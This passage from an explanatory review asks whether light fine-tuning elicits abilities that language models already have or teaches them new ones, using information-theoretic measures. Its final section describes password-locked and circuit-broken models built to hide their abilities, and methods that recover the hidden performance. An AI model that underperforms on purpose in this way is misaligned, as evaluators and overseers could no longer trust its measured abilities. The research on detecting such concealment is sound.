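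*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* similarly compares models of different sizes. Fine-tuning on just 29 solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such solutions. They may have learned the style without the ability. This is evidence that fine-tuning elicited an existing ability in the large model, but it may instead have taught a new one, because a larger network may also learn more from each example.

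The model in *LIMO* also improved on Chinese examinations, although its 817 training examples included no problems in Chinese. Its score on questions from China's graduate entrance examination rose from 48.2% to 73.4%. It cannot have learned Chinese from those examples, so it already had at least that part of the ability. It may still have learned a method from the English solutions and applied it in Chinese.

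### What the examples contain

Muennighoff and colleagues compared several training sets, and their results show how little the number of examples reveals:

| Training examples | Number | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.7% |
| Chosen only for variety | 1,000 | 26.7% |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | 36.7% |
| Chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% |
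| DeepSeek's own training set, used for a separate model | 800,000 | 72.6% |

The carefully chosen 1,000 examples did almost as well as all 59,000, given that one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. But another 1,000 from the same pool produced no gain. Choosing the examples well took a lot of work, much of it done by other models. Ye, Huang and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used several models, including DeepSeek R1, to discard the easier ones.

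Stronger models also wrote many of the solutions. Google's Gemini produced the reasoning for *s1*, and both people and models, again including DeepSeek R1, wrote the solutions in *LIMO*. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, can transfer a lot through a few examples. A long solution can show when to give up on an approach, how to check a step and how to split a problem into cases. Donoway and colleagues showed with their list of rules that even one short example can remove many bits of uncertainty. *Bits That Count* (2026) therefore measures the information a model absorbs instead of counting examples.

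To test how much the quality of solutions mattered, Ye, Huang and colleagues sorted the available solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality and trained a model on each level. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on the AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on the worst. If the examples had only signalled which existing ability to use, rough solutions might have worked nearly as well. However, the worst solutions contained only a few bare steps with little checking, so they may have signalled a different and less effective way of working.

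The training data in *s1* also points towards elicitation. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions to be correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and the model still improved. Evidently, it did not mainly learn correct answers from this data, although a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps.

Pretraining may also have included problems very similar to the test problems. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training examples that shared long phrases with the test problems, but they could not filter Qwen's pretraining text. If the model had already seen the solutions, fine-tuning might only have made it better at recalling them. That would count as elicitation, but of a memory of particular problems rather than a general ability to reason.

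Some gains come from learning the expected form of an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model repeatedly on a single problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, but only 8.6 points of that gain went beyond correcting the format of its answers. The other 29 points show that the model could already solve many of the problems but was losing credit for how it presented its answers.

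### Trained parameters as a limit on information

The number of trained parameters sets a firmer limit on how much information fine-tuning can add than the number of examples does. The added information can't exceed what those parameters can store, however much data a researcher uses.

An earlier paper led by Elizabeth Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), measures how much a model gains when researchers train only a few randomly chosen parameters. It reports the gain as a share of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if the pretrained model scores 40% and the fully fine-tuned one scores 80%, a score of 60% recovers half the gap. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

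A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. The pattern held across several subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. A smooth curve has no obvious point where elicitation ends and teaching begins, and the paper describes its measurements only as a potential way to tell them apart.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 5,000 takes about 12.3 bits, so 100 parameters could record the translations of about 130 words. Like ten sentence pairs, they are far too few to teach a model fluent Finnish.

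The limit of 1,600 bits applies if the researcher chose the 100 parameters without regard to the task, such as at random. Otherwise, the choice itself could convey about 2,700 more bits, because there are so many ways to choose 100 parameters from seven billion.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the two most important directions in each weight matrix and combines them in fixed, random ways. Training adjusts only how strongly to apply each combination, and all the matrices can share the same few strengths. Training 13 parameters, which take up only 208 bits, can therefore affect the whole network.

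Morris and colleagues trained the parameters by reinforcement learning, which favours the model's attempts that reach the right answer. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters on written solutions raised it only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that written solutions contain many irrelevant details, which a tiny update is too small to store, whereas a reward gives at most one bit per attempt. Distillation cannot explain the reinforcement learning result, because the model wrote all the solutions itself.

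The size of the gain is less certain. In another set of results in the same paper, which takes its starting scores from an earlier study, the same model starts at 88.2% and reaches only 91.8% with 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the prompt or the scoring. The evidence is better on harder tests. Across six benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the way to the 55.2% that full fine-tuning reached.

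Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Their smallest experiment fits this theory well. They trained a single parameter, which could only strengthen or weaken one random change to the network, and the GSM8K score rose by about four points. Such a change is unlikely to contain a new method of solving problems, but it could easily make the model write more steps.

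Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. Since the updates were equally small, the difference must come from the models. Qwen may have had more latent mathematical ability, or it may have seen similar problems during pretraining, a possibility that Morris and colleagues raise.

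In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLoRA's parameters on ten models from four families without gradients. They tried a setting of the parameters, counted how many problems the model solved, and used a statistical model to choose the next setting. With four parameters or fewer, this matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning.

In tests that optimised each model's most likely answer, the search overtook the final accuracy of reinforcement learning after an average of about 2,000 attempts at problems, compared with 101,000 for reinforcement learning. The only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded, so the search received at most about 2,000 bits. Four parameters of 16 bits each could store only 64 bits. However, the study compares two training methods with each other, so where they tied on a Llama or Mistral model, both may have produced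 only small gains.

### Gains from further training

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a few fine-tuning examples are often not enough to reach full performance, though they should be if later training only selects a format. Performance on mathematics, coding and other tasks kept rising with the number of examples, roughly following a power law. In mathematics, a handful of examples settled the style of the answers long before accuracy levelled off.

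Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, report that Nathan Lambert (2025) makes a similar objection and that both critiques find the hypothesis incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of training a model needs depends on the target score. A little training may produce a high score even if the last few points take far more. Their own measure, task complexity, accounts for this by taking the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

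The results in *s1* fit this reply, since 1,000 examples brought the model to 50.0% while the model trained on 800,000 reached 72.6%. The reply makes the hypothesis easier to defend but weaker, since the original claim covered almost all of a model's abilities. But the critics' evidence does not prove that the later examples taught anything new, because a model might need many examples before it uses an existing ability reliably.

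*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and chat models lies in a small set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning may be less superficial. Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained only a model's final layer and found that this was not enough for good results on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that an ability can be present without being readable from the last layer. The final layer of a large model often has hundreds of millions of parameters, so TinyLoRA's results with far fewer suggest that the location of the trained parameters can matter more than their number.

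Facts make a cleaner test than skills because a model usually cannot work out a fact it has not learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) asked a model many factual questions and sampled repeated answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it made more mistakes about facts it had known before.

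Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) apply the same idea to biomedical codes in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They describe some facts as present in a model's weights but not reliably given in its single most likely answer, and they look for these facts before training by sampling answers at random. They then measure how long an eight-billion-parameter Llama model takes to learn each code over 20 passes through the data. They also hold back 400 pairs of terms and codes from training. Because the codes are largely arbitrary, learning one would give the model almost no help with another. If the model gave the right codes for many of the held-back terms, it would almost certainly have stored those codes before this training.

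Fast learning is fair evidence of prior knowledge when the task is to learn arbitrary facts, but weaker evidence when the task is to learn a skill, because one new rule can cover thousands of cases.

### What a small update supports

A small update is strong evidence of elicitation when the ability, such as fluent translation, needs far more information than the update could store. The likelihood ratio then favors elicitation because the update had almost no chance of producing the ability in a model that lacked it.

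An instruction for adding base-8 numbers can fit in the 208 bits of 13 parameters. In Python, the expression `oct(int(a,8)+int(b,8))` does this addition, and its 22 characters take 176 bits to store. A neural network does not run Python, but a correction to its procedure for decimal addition might take even fewer bits, so training a handful of parameters could teach it to add in base 8.

Success after a small update proves that the ability was reachable, and the fewer bits the update holds, the less information the network can have been missing. But reachability isn't enough to show awareness, for much the same reason that representability isn't. Even four 16-bit parameters have 2⁶⁴ possible settings, about 18 billion billion, and some of these would make the network follow wrong rules.

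## Evidence from information measures

Counting bits makes the argument from small updates more exact. A change that takes *k* bits to write down has at most 2ᵏ possible values, so if everything else stays fixed, it can select at most 2ᵏ behaviours. An ability that takes far more than *k* bits to describe must come mostly from the network and the rest of the setup, such as the training program and the prompt.

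Suppose a 13-parameter update of 208 bits makes a network translate 5,000 words into Finnish. At about 12.3 bits per word, the dictionary takes about 61,000 bits to write down. The original network, the program that runs it and the update are enough to reproduce the dictionary, so together they must contain about 61,000 bits of information about it. The update accounts for at most 208 of these, and a general program for running language models contains no Finnish, so nearly all of the dictionary must have come from the original network.

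The training data also limit *k*, because anyone with the original network, the training program and the examples can repeat the training and get the same update. A base-8 sum such as "25 + 16 = 43" has 12 characters, so ten of them take 960 bits at 8 bits per character. Training on these ten sums can't add more than 960 bits of information about base 8, even if it changes billions of weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this point to criticize researchers who compress a fine-tuning update to one bit per weight and treat the result as a sign of how little the model learned. For a model with three billion weights, the compressed update takes three billion bits, while a training set for school mathematics takes about 30 million.

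The same count bounds the probability of passing the test by luck. If each of 2ᵏ behaviours unrelated to the task would pass with probability 2⁻ᶜ, the chance that at least one passes is at most 2ᵏ⁻ᶜ. With *k* = 208 and *c* = 300, that is about one in 5 × 10²⁷. A researcher could use this figure in the likelihood ratio as the probability of unlocking in a network that lacked the ability, but only if the network had nothing relevant to build on, unlike a network that already adds in decimal when it learns base 8.

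### How much an update stores

A 16-bit parameter usually stores much less than 16 bits of usable information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters, the small matrices that low-rank adaptation adds to a frozen network, to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a set of 2,048, so specifying a sequence took 704 bits. Because the text was random, if the trained network could encode a sequence in fewer bits, the saving had to come from information stored during training.

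The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. *How much can language models memorize?* gives a similar figure of about 3.6 bits for whole GPT-type models. Tan and colleagues regard their own figures as lower limits, since storage was still rising slowly when training stopped. The counting argument needs an upper limit on *k*, and the only safe one is the full size of the stored numbers.

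Their figures also show that an update with relatively few parameters can still store a lot of information. A rank-16 adapter for a model with seven billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it can store 80 million bits, enough for about 1,300 dictionaries like the one above. If a network began to translate Finnish after training such an adapter on plenty of data, the counting argument could not rule out that the adapter had learned the vocabulary.

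An adapter does not need a pretrained network to store information. When the researchers also trained a single number that scaled the outputs, an adapter on a randomly initialised network stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 bits it stored on a pretrained one.

The training method affects how much information an update takes from its examples. Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on three-digit addition, using either worked answers or reinforcement learning. Both methods raised its accuracy from 77% to about 94%. After training on worked answers, the adapter held about 193 bits of information specific to the 2,000 training examples, compared with about 57 bits after reinforcement learning.

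A second experiment planted secret two-digit codes among the training answers. Training on the answers stored 92% of the codes' information in the model. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so was rarely rewarded. An ability that appears after reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to have come from the training answers. But reinforcement learning could still assemble a new procedure from steps the model sometimes produces.

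A finished update may also contain far more information than it needs. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) compressed trained adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement. For the same mathematics data, the smallest file used 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model specialised for mathematics. The specialised model needed more bits, so a smaller file does not always mean more prior ability. The 90% refers to each model's own improvement, so the two files did not have to reach the same score. The specialised model may have had less left to learn, in a form that was harder to compress.

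One of their experiments gives better evidence of elicitation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems that each had the right final answer but the worked explanation from another problem. The model's score on GSM8K fell from 77.6% before fine-tuning to 23.7% after. When they heavily compressed the same adapter, the score rose to 82.9%, above the original. The mismatched explanations can hardly have taught the model to reason about these problems. The gain more likely came from something simple, such as the form of the answers, although the correct final answers may also have helped.

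### Task complexity

The counting argument also depends on the ability's description length, which is the length of the shortest program that does the task. This length is easy to overstate. The Python expression given earlier gets all 100 base-8 sums right and takes only 176 bits. Estimating the length from the odds of guessing correctly would give 600 bits, because someone who chose each answer at random from the 64 two-digit numbers in base 8 would get all 100 sums right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰.

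Vergara-Browne and colleagues call this length task complexity. For a task *T* and a target score *d*, they define three quantities:

- *C*(*T* at *d*) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least *d* on the task.
- *C*(*T* at *d* | model) is the length of the shortest such program when it can also read the model's weights.
- *I*(*T* at *d*; model) = *C*(*T* at *d*) − *C*(*T* at *d* | model) is the information that the model holds about the task at that score.

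Suppose a program needs 50 million bits to solve 90% of school word problems on its own, but only 5,000 bits if it can use a certain model. That model holds 49,995,000 bits of information about the task. No model can hold much more than 176 bits about base-8 addition, however well it adds, because a program needs little more than that to do the task without a model. The measure is therefore most useful for abilities that are hard to program.

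Access to a model can't make the shortest program for a task longer, since the program can ignore the weights. The information a model holds about a task also can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the model, apart from a constant that depends on the programming language.

No general method can calculate these lengths. The shortest program can be no longer than any program that works, so experiments can set an upper limit on the complexity given a model. Finding the complexity without a model would require showing that no shorter program works. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore do not measure *I* directly. They define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many tasks of practical interest need a long program without a model but only a short one with a pretrained model.

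They tested it on three models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, which have 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as avoiding commas. They built programs in three ways:

- Some programs put instructions or worked examples in the prompt.
- Some contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering.
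- Some contained the weights of an adapter.

To save space, the researchers used the model itself to compress the text in the first two kinds of program, so an example that the model predicted well took few bits. They did not count the standard Python libraries.

Without adaptation, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%. Longer programs did not add much. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. The best scores on IFEval required programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

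Of the program's 4,358 bits, ordinary code takes up 3,704 for prompting or 2,832 for training on examples, which leaves only about 650 to 1,530 bits for the instructions and examples. A program that interprets and solves English word problems could not fit in so little space. This is strong evidence that Olmo3 32B supplied most of what the task required, but it does not show whether the model had a complete method for solving such problems or only parts of one.

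Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not specify how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial. They found no principled way to choose a length and a score, so they report the whole trade-off between them. A reader who wants a yes-or-no answer about prior ability has to choose the cut-off.

They also count only the finished program, not the search that produced it. The search for the mathematics program had access to 395,000 worked problems. The counting argument still holds, because whatever the search found had to fit into the program. But someone without those problems might never find a program that short, so low complexity does not mean the ability is easy to unlock in practice.

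Program length also ignores running time. A program of a few hundred characters could generate a million base-8 sums, train a network on them and then run it on the test. The program would be just as short if the network had encoded nothing about base 8 beforehand and learned the whole procedure from the sums. When a short program can perform a task, low complexity given the model is therefore no evidence of elicitation.

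### Random, pretrained and post-trained networks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated their measurements on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Comparing the results shows what each stage of training contributed.

Olmo3 7B's best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. On IFEval, its best scores were 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% with pretrained weights. The 26.6% probably overstates the random network's ability, because meaningless text can satisfy some IFEval instructions, such as avoiding commas.

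Pretraining made these scores possible, but reaching them often took long programs. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval. SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the entire model, and a program that long can contain a full set of replacement weights, so the counting argument gives no reason to credit the pretrained network with the ability. The comparison with random weights is more informative, because the same methods failed on a network without pretraining.

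Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. After post-training, programs of less than a kilobyte were enough for high scores, and making them longer than 10,000 bits had little effect.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as post-training resurfacing what the model learned in pretraining. The result is equally compatible with post-training teaching the model something new. The weights don't count toward the program's length, so anything post-training writes into them no longer has to be in the program, whether or not it was new. Post-training was also far from light. It used about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3 and 180 for Olmo3, including training data for GSM8K and IFEval in both cases. The researchers also identify a middle stage of 3.2 trillion tokens between SmolLM3's pretraining and post-training.

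### Excess description length

*Bits That Count* uses excess description length (EDL), a measure that tracks training as it happens and is based on prequential coding. In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of a network and the same list of questions, but only the sender has the answers. She sends the first answer in a code based on the network's predictions, in which an answer with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Both then train their copies on that answer in the same way, and she uses the updated predictions to send the next one. As the network improves, the answers take fewer bits.

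By the end, the receiver has everything he needs to reproduce the trained network. But part of the total cost comes from uncertainty that the training did not remove. EDL subtracts that part:

EDL = (sum of the costs of the *n* training answers, each measured before training on it) − *n* × (average cost of a new answer after training)

The average cost of a new answer after training is the final test loss. Suppose that a network trains on four base-8 sums, with these results:

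| Sum | Probability of the right answer before training on it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Second | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Third | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 1 bit |

The code lengths add up to 8 bits. If each new sum takes 0.5 bits to encode after training, the EDL is 8 − 4 × 0.5 = 6 bits.

Another network might start and finish at the same level but need ten sums to get there, with the answers taking 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode. Its EDL is 25 − 10 × 0.5 = 20 bits, so it absorbed more than three times as much information to reach the same result. If a network learned nothing, every answer would take 4 bits both during and after training, and its EDL would be 0. A low EDL is therefore a sign of elicitation only when the network has also improved a great deal.

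*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a closely related measure, epiplexity, for observers with limited computing power. A simple estimate of it is the area between the training loss curve and the curve's final level. Epiplexity counts any structure that a model extracts from data, whether or not it is useful for a particular task, so it is less suited than EDL to questions about a single ability.

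### Simplified cases

A few artificial cases show what EDL measures. In the first, a coin toss sets each label, so encoding a label takes 1 bit before training, and encoding a new label still takes 1 bit afterwards. For 100 labels, the EDL is 100 − 100 × 1 = 0, even if the network has memorised all of them. One adapter that Tan and colleagues trained on random tokens stored more than 600,000 bits, but these would not add to the EDL because they did not help to predict new sequences. EDL can fall below zero if memorising makes a network overconfident about new answers.

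In hypothesis collapse, one example singles out the right rule. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 equally likely rules for checking sums, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" when asked whether 25 + 16 is 43. The learner therefore gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the training example is labeled "yes", encoding that label takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and the label also identifies the right rule. If that rule predicts every later answer with certainty, the final test loss is zero and the EDL is 10 bits.

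But the learner expects to hear "no", which costs only about 0.0014 bits and eliminates a single rule. Weighting each answer by its probability gives the expected cost:

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

The learner's uncertainty about the rule also falls by 0.011 bits on average. A yes-or-no answer can therefore provide many bits when it is surprising, but no more than one bit on average.

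A researcher who already knows the right rule can teach the learner more than an average example would by choosing the question. If she picks the one question to which only her rule answers "yes", the learner gets all 10 bits from a single example. EDL measures the information in the answers but not in the choice of questions. If the learner knew that she always chose this way, the question alone would reveal the rule, and the answer would add no information. *LIMO* selected 817 training problems from tens of millions, and this selection may likewise have passed on information that EDL would miss.

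A third case describes a task with many separate parts. Suppose that it depends on 100 pieces of knowledge, and that each example uses one of them at random. Once the network has seen a piece, it saves 5 bits on every later example that uses it. The expected EDL after *n* examples is then approximately

100 × 5 × [1 − (1 + *n*/100) × *e*^(−*n*/100)]

| Examples | Pieces seen | Total EDL | EDL per example |
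|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 9 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 179 | 83 | 267 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 bits | 0.50 bits |

After 20 examples, most new questions still depend on pieces that have not appeared in training, so the network's test loss has barely fallen. As the network learns more pieces, each example contributes more to its general performance. Once it has learned nearly all of them, further examples mostly repeat pieces it has already learned. The EDL per example therefore rises, peaks at about 1.8 examples per piece, and then falls.

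The last case concerns answer format. A network often learns to begin with "The answer is" long before it learns to find the answer. The EDL per example can drop once the network has learned the format and rise again as the ability develops. A researcher who stopped during the drop might mistake a new ability for an old one. Scoring only the answer avoids most of this problem.

Averages can also hide an ability that few questions require. If training lowers the loss by 10 bits on one test question in 1,000, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. The EDL would be small even though the network had learned something entirely new.

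### Patterns of elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count* reports that reaching comparable performance takes orders of magnitude less information through elicitation than through teaching. A few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of what a model could do. This agrees with *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which treats trained parameters as a way to reach knowledge the model already has.

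As the training set grew, the EDL per example fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching, as it does for the network that collects 100 pieces of knowledge. The experiments covered several model families, including Llama and Qwen, and tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero, so it did not simply reflect the amount of training.

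These patterns might have reflected the difficulty of the tasks rather than what the models already knew. The researchers tested this by changing the models' prior knowledge. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained it on a related task. The related task now showed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference.

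It is weaker evidence that the whole ability was there beforehand, because the earlier lesson covered a related skill and the model may still have had to learn how to apply it. Suppose a network lacks one piece of knowledge, worth 5 bits, that every example uses. It would learn the piece from the first example and nothing from later ones. Its EDL would stay at 5 bits, so its EDL per example would fall from the start, to 2.5 bits after two examples and 0.5 after ten. Elicitation produces the same pattern, but here the first example taught the network something it lacked. In base-8 addition, the missing piece might be carrying at eight instead of ten, if every training sum involves a carry. A falling curve with a small total suggests that little was missing, but a model can lack a procedure because of one small missing part.

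The study also compared low-rank adaptation with full fine-tuning to find when small adapters start to do worse. In teaching, adapters began to do clearly worse when the EDL exceeded about 1 bit per trained parameter. That is not far below the 2.0 to 3.4 bits that Tan and colleagues found an adapter can store, so the adapters may have been running out of room. In elicitation, they began to do worse at only 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, when they should have had plenty of room left. The reason for these thresholds is unknown, which makes them less reliable as a test of prior ability on a new task.

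EDL also depends on the training method. If the network that learned from four sums trains again from the same starting point with a lower learning rate, each step changes its weights less, and the four answers might take 4, 3, 3 and 3 bits to encode. If further passes over the same sums bring it to the same test loss of 0.5 bits, its EDL is 13 − 2 = 11 bits, compared with 6 before, even though the network started both runs with the same knowledge. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore need the same training method, and even then the method may suit one model better than another. Differences in training are less likely to explain a tenfold gap in EDL than a twofold one.

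EDL also does not show what the network represents. A network that learns to carry at eight and one that memorises the base-8 sums of all 36 pairs of digits would have the same EDL if they gave the same probabilities throughout training. Likewise, a network that had a base-8 procedure in its inner layers, but never used it in its answers, could have the same EDL as one that quickly built such a procedure from its decimal one.

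For the learner with an explicit list of rules, EDL would come close to measuring awareness. If its rules make definite predictions and the examples eliminate all but the right one, its EDL is log₂(1/*prior*), where *prior* is the probability it initially gave that rule. A prior of 1% for base 8 gives 6.6 bits, and a prior of one in a million gives about 20. If base 8 is not on the list, the learner gives the right answer to 25 + 16 a probability of zero, and encoding that answer would take infinitely many bits. A neural network gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, and training can build a procedure it lacked, so its EDL is finite whether or not it had the procedure before training.

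## Evidence from experiments where the hidden ability is known

When light fine-tuning unlocks an ability in an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain what the model could do beforehand. Some researchers therefore start with a model that can do a task, train it to stop showing the ability, and test whether light fine-tuning brings it back. The share of hidden abilities that return is an estimate of P(unlocking | ability present), the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Estimating the denominator, P(unlocking | ability absent), requires models that never had the ability, which researchers can make by removing a subject from the pretraining data.

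### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. In the training data, problems with the password were paired with answers from a strong model, and problems without it were paired with answers from a weaker model. The password-locked models learned to imitate both, so someone without the password would see only the weaker performance. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there and to measure how well a model would perform if the ability were fully recovered.

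They locked models of about seven billion parameters on four main tasks:

- writing short programs (3,837 problems)
- competition mathematics (12,500 problems)
- explaining the mistake in a faulty program (3,726 problems)
- MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions (15,439 in this experiment)

They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password. For programming and mathematics, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The training repeated the same examples many times, so it still took many gradient steps. MMLU required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer is harder to memorise and more informative than a multiple-choice answer, which carries only about two bits when there are four options.

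On the program-explaining task, the models stayed well below their hidden level however many examples they received, probably because the reference explanations used for fine-tuning were worse than those the strong model had learned to write by reinforcement learning. When the researchers used the strong model's answers as examples, the locked models recovered almost completely on every task. When the examples were solutions by a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their hidden level. Someone who did not know the hidden level could easily have mistaken these partial recoveries for the whole ability.

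The unlocking also spread to problems unlike the examples. In one test, each subject had its own password. Training on 512 examples from one subject usually improved performance on the others about as much as training on examples from every subject, although the results varied on MMLU. In another test, examples of either programming or mathematics helped unlock both. Fine-tuning apparently weakened a general tendency to give poor answers. However, examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked had little effect.

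Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without showing any. This recovered most of the ability to write and explain programs, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated rarely found a correct solution. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing from a model trained to produce random tokens when the password was absent, because there were no successes to reward. All these models had the ability, so the failures came from the method.

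A lock added late in training might be easier to remove than one present from the start. The researchers tested this with very small models (18 million parameters) that applied chains of simple functions to strings of digits. Some models learned all the functions before receiving the lock, while others learned the functions and the lock together. Those that learned them together needed two to four times as many examples to reach the same level of recovery, but the number was still small.

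### Hiding an ability more deeply

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built a more stubborn lock. They took password-locked models and added circuit-breaking, a kind of training that changes a model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. They then compared three ways of recovering the ability:

- **Prompting** worked on multiple-choice questions for both kinds of model.
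- **Steering**, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed on multiple-choice questions for both kinds.
- **Fine-tuning** was the only method that recovered programming ability from the circuit-broken models.

They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible and suggest that combining methods improves recovery. Work published in 2026 complicates their findings on steering and fine-tuning.

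Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, made steering work on password-locked models. They compared each model's activity with and without the password to find the direction in which it differed. They then set the activity along that direction to its with-password level at a few layers, rather than adding a fixed amount. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance without changing any weights. A change in a random direction recovered nothing.

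They also tested the password-locked models Hofstätter and colleagues released, and recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models and 44% on a Gemma model. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the activity passed a threshold, then rose steeply, which may explain why smaller changes had failed.

The change was the same for every question, and a direction found with school science questions also worked on questions from a different field. The change therefore can't have supplied the answers, so the networks must have encoded them already. But Le and colleagues had to use the password to get examples of the model's activity when it was answering well. For a natural latent ability, there may be no such activity to copy. The method also failed on circuit-broken models, which still did not produce coherent text.

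Fine-tuning is less dependable than the earlier results suggested. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on both kinds of lock in two Mistral models, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. Their own method trains only a few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. It picks the heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with related heads when the model underperforms. The table shows accuracy after each method.

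| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked instruction model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruction model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
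| Training selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt. No method was best on all four models, so anyone who tried only one method would have underestimated at least one model.

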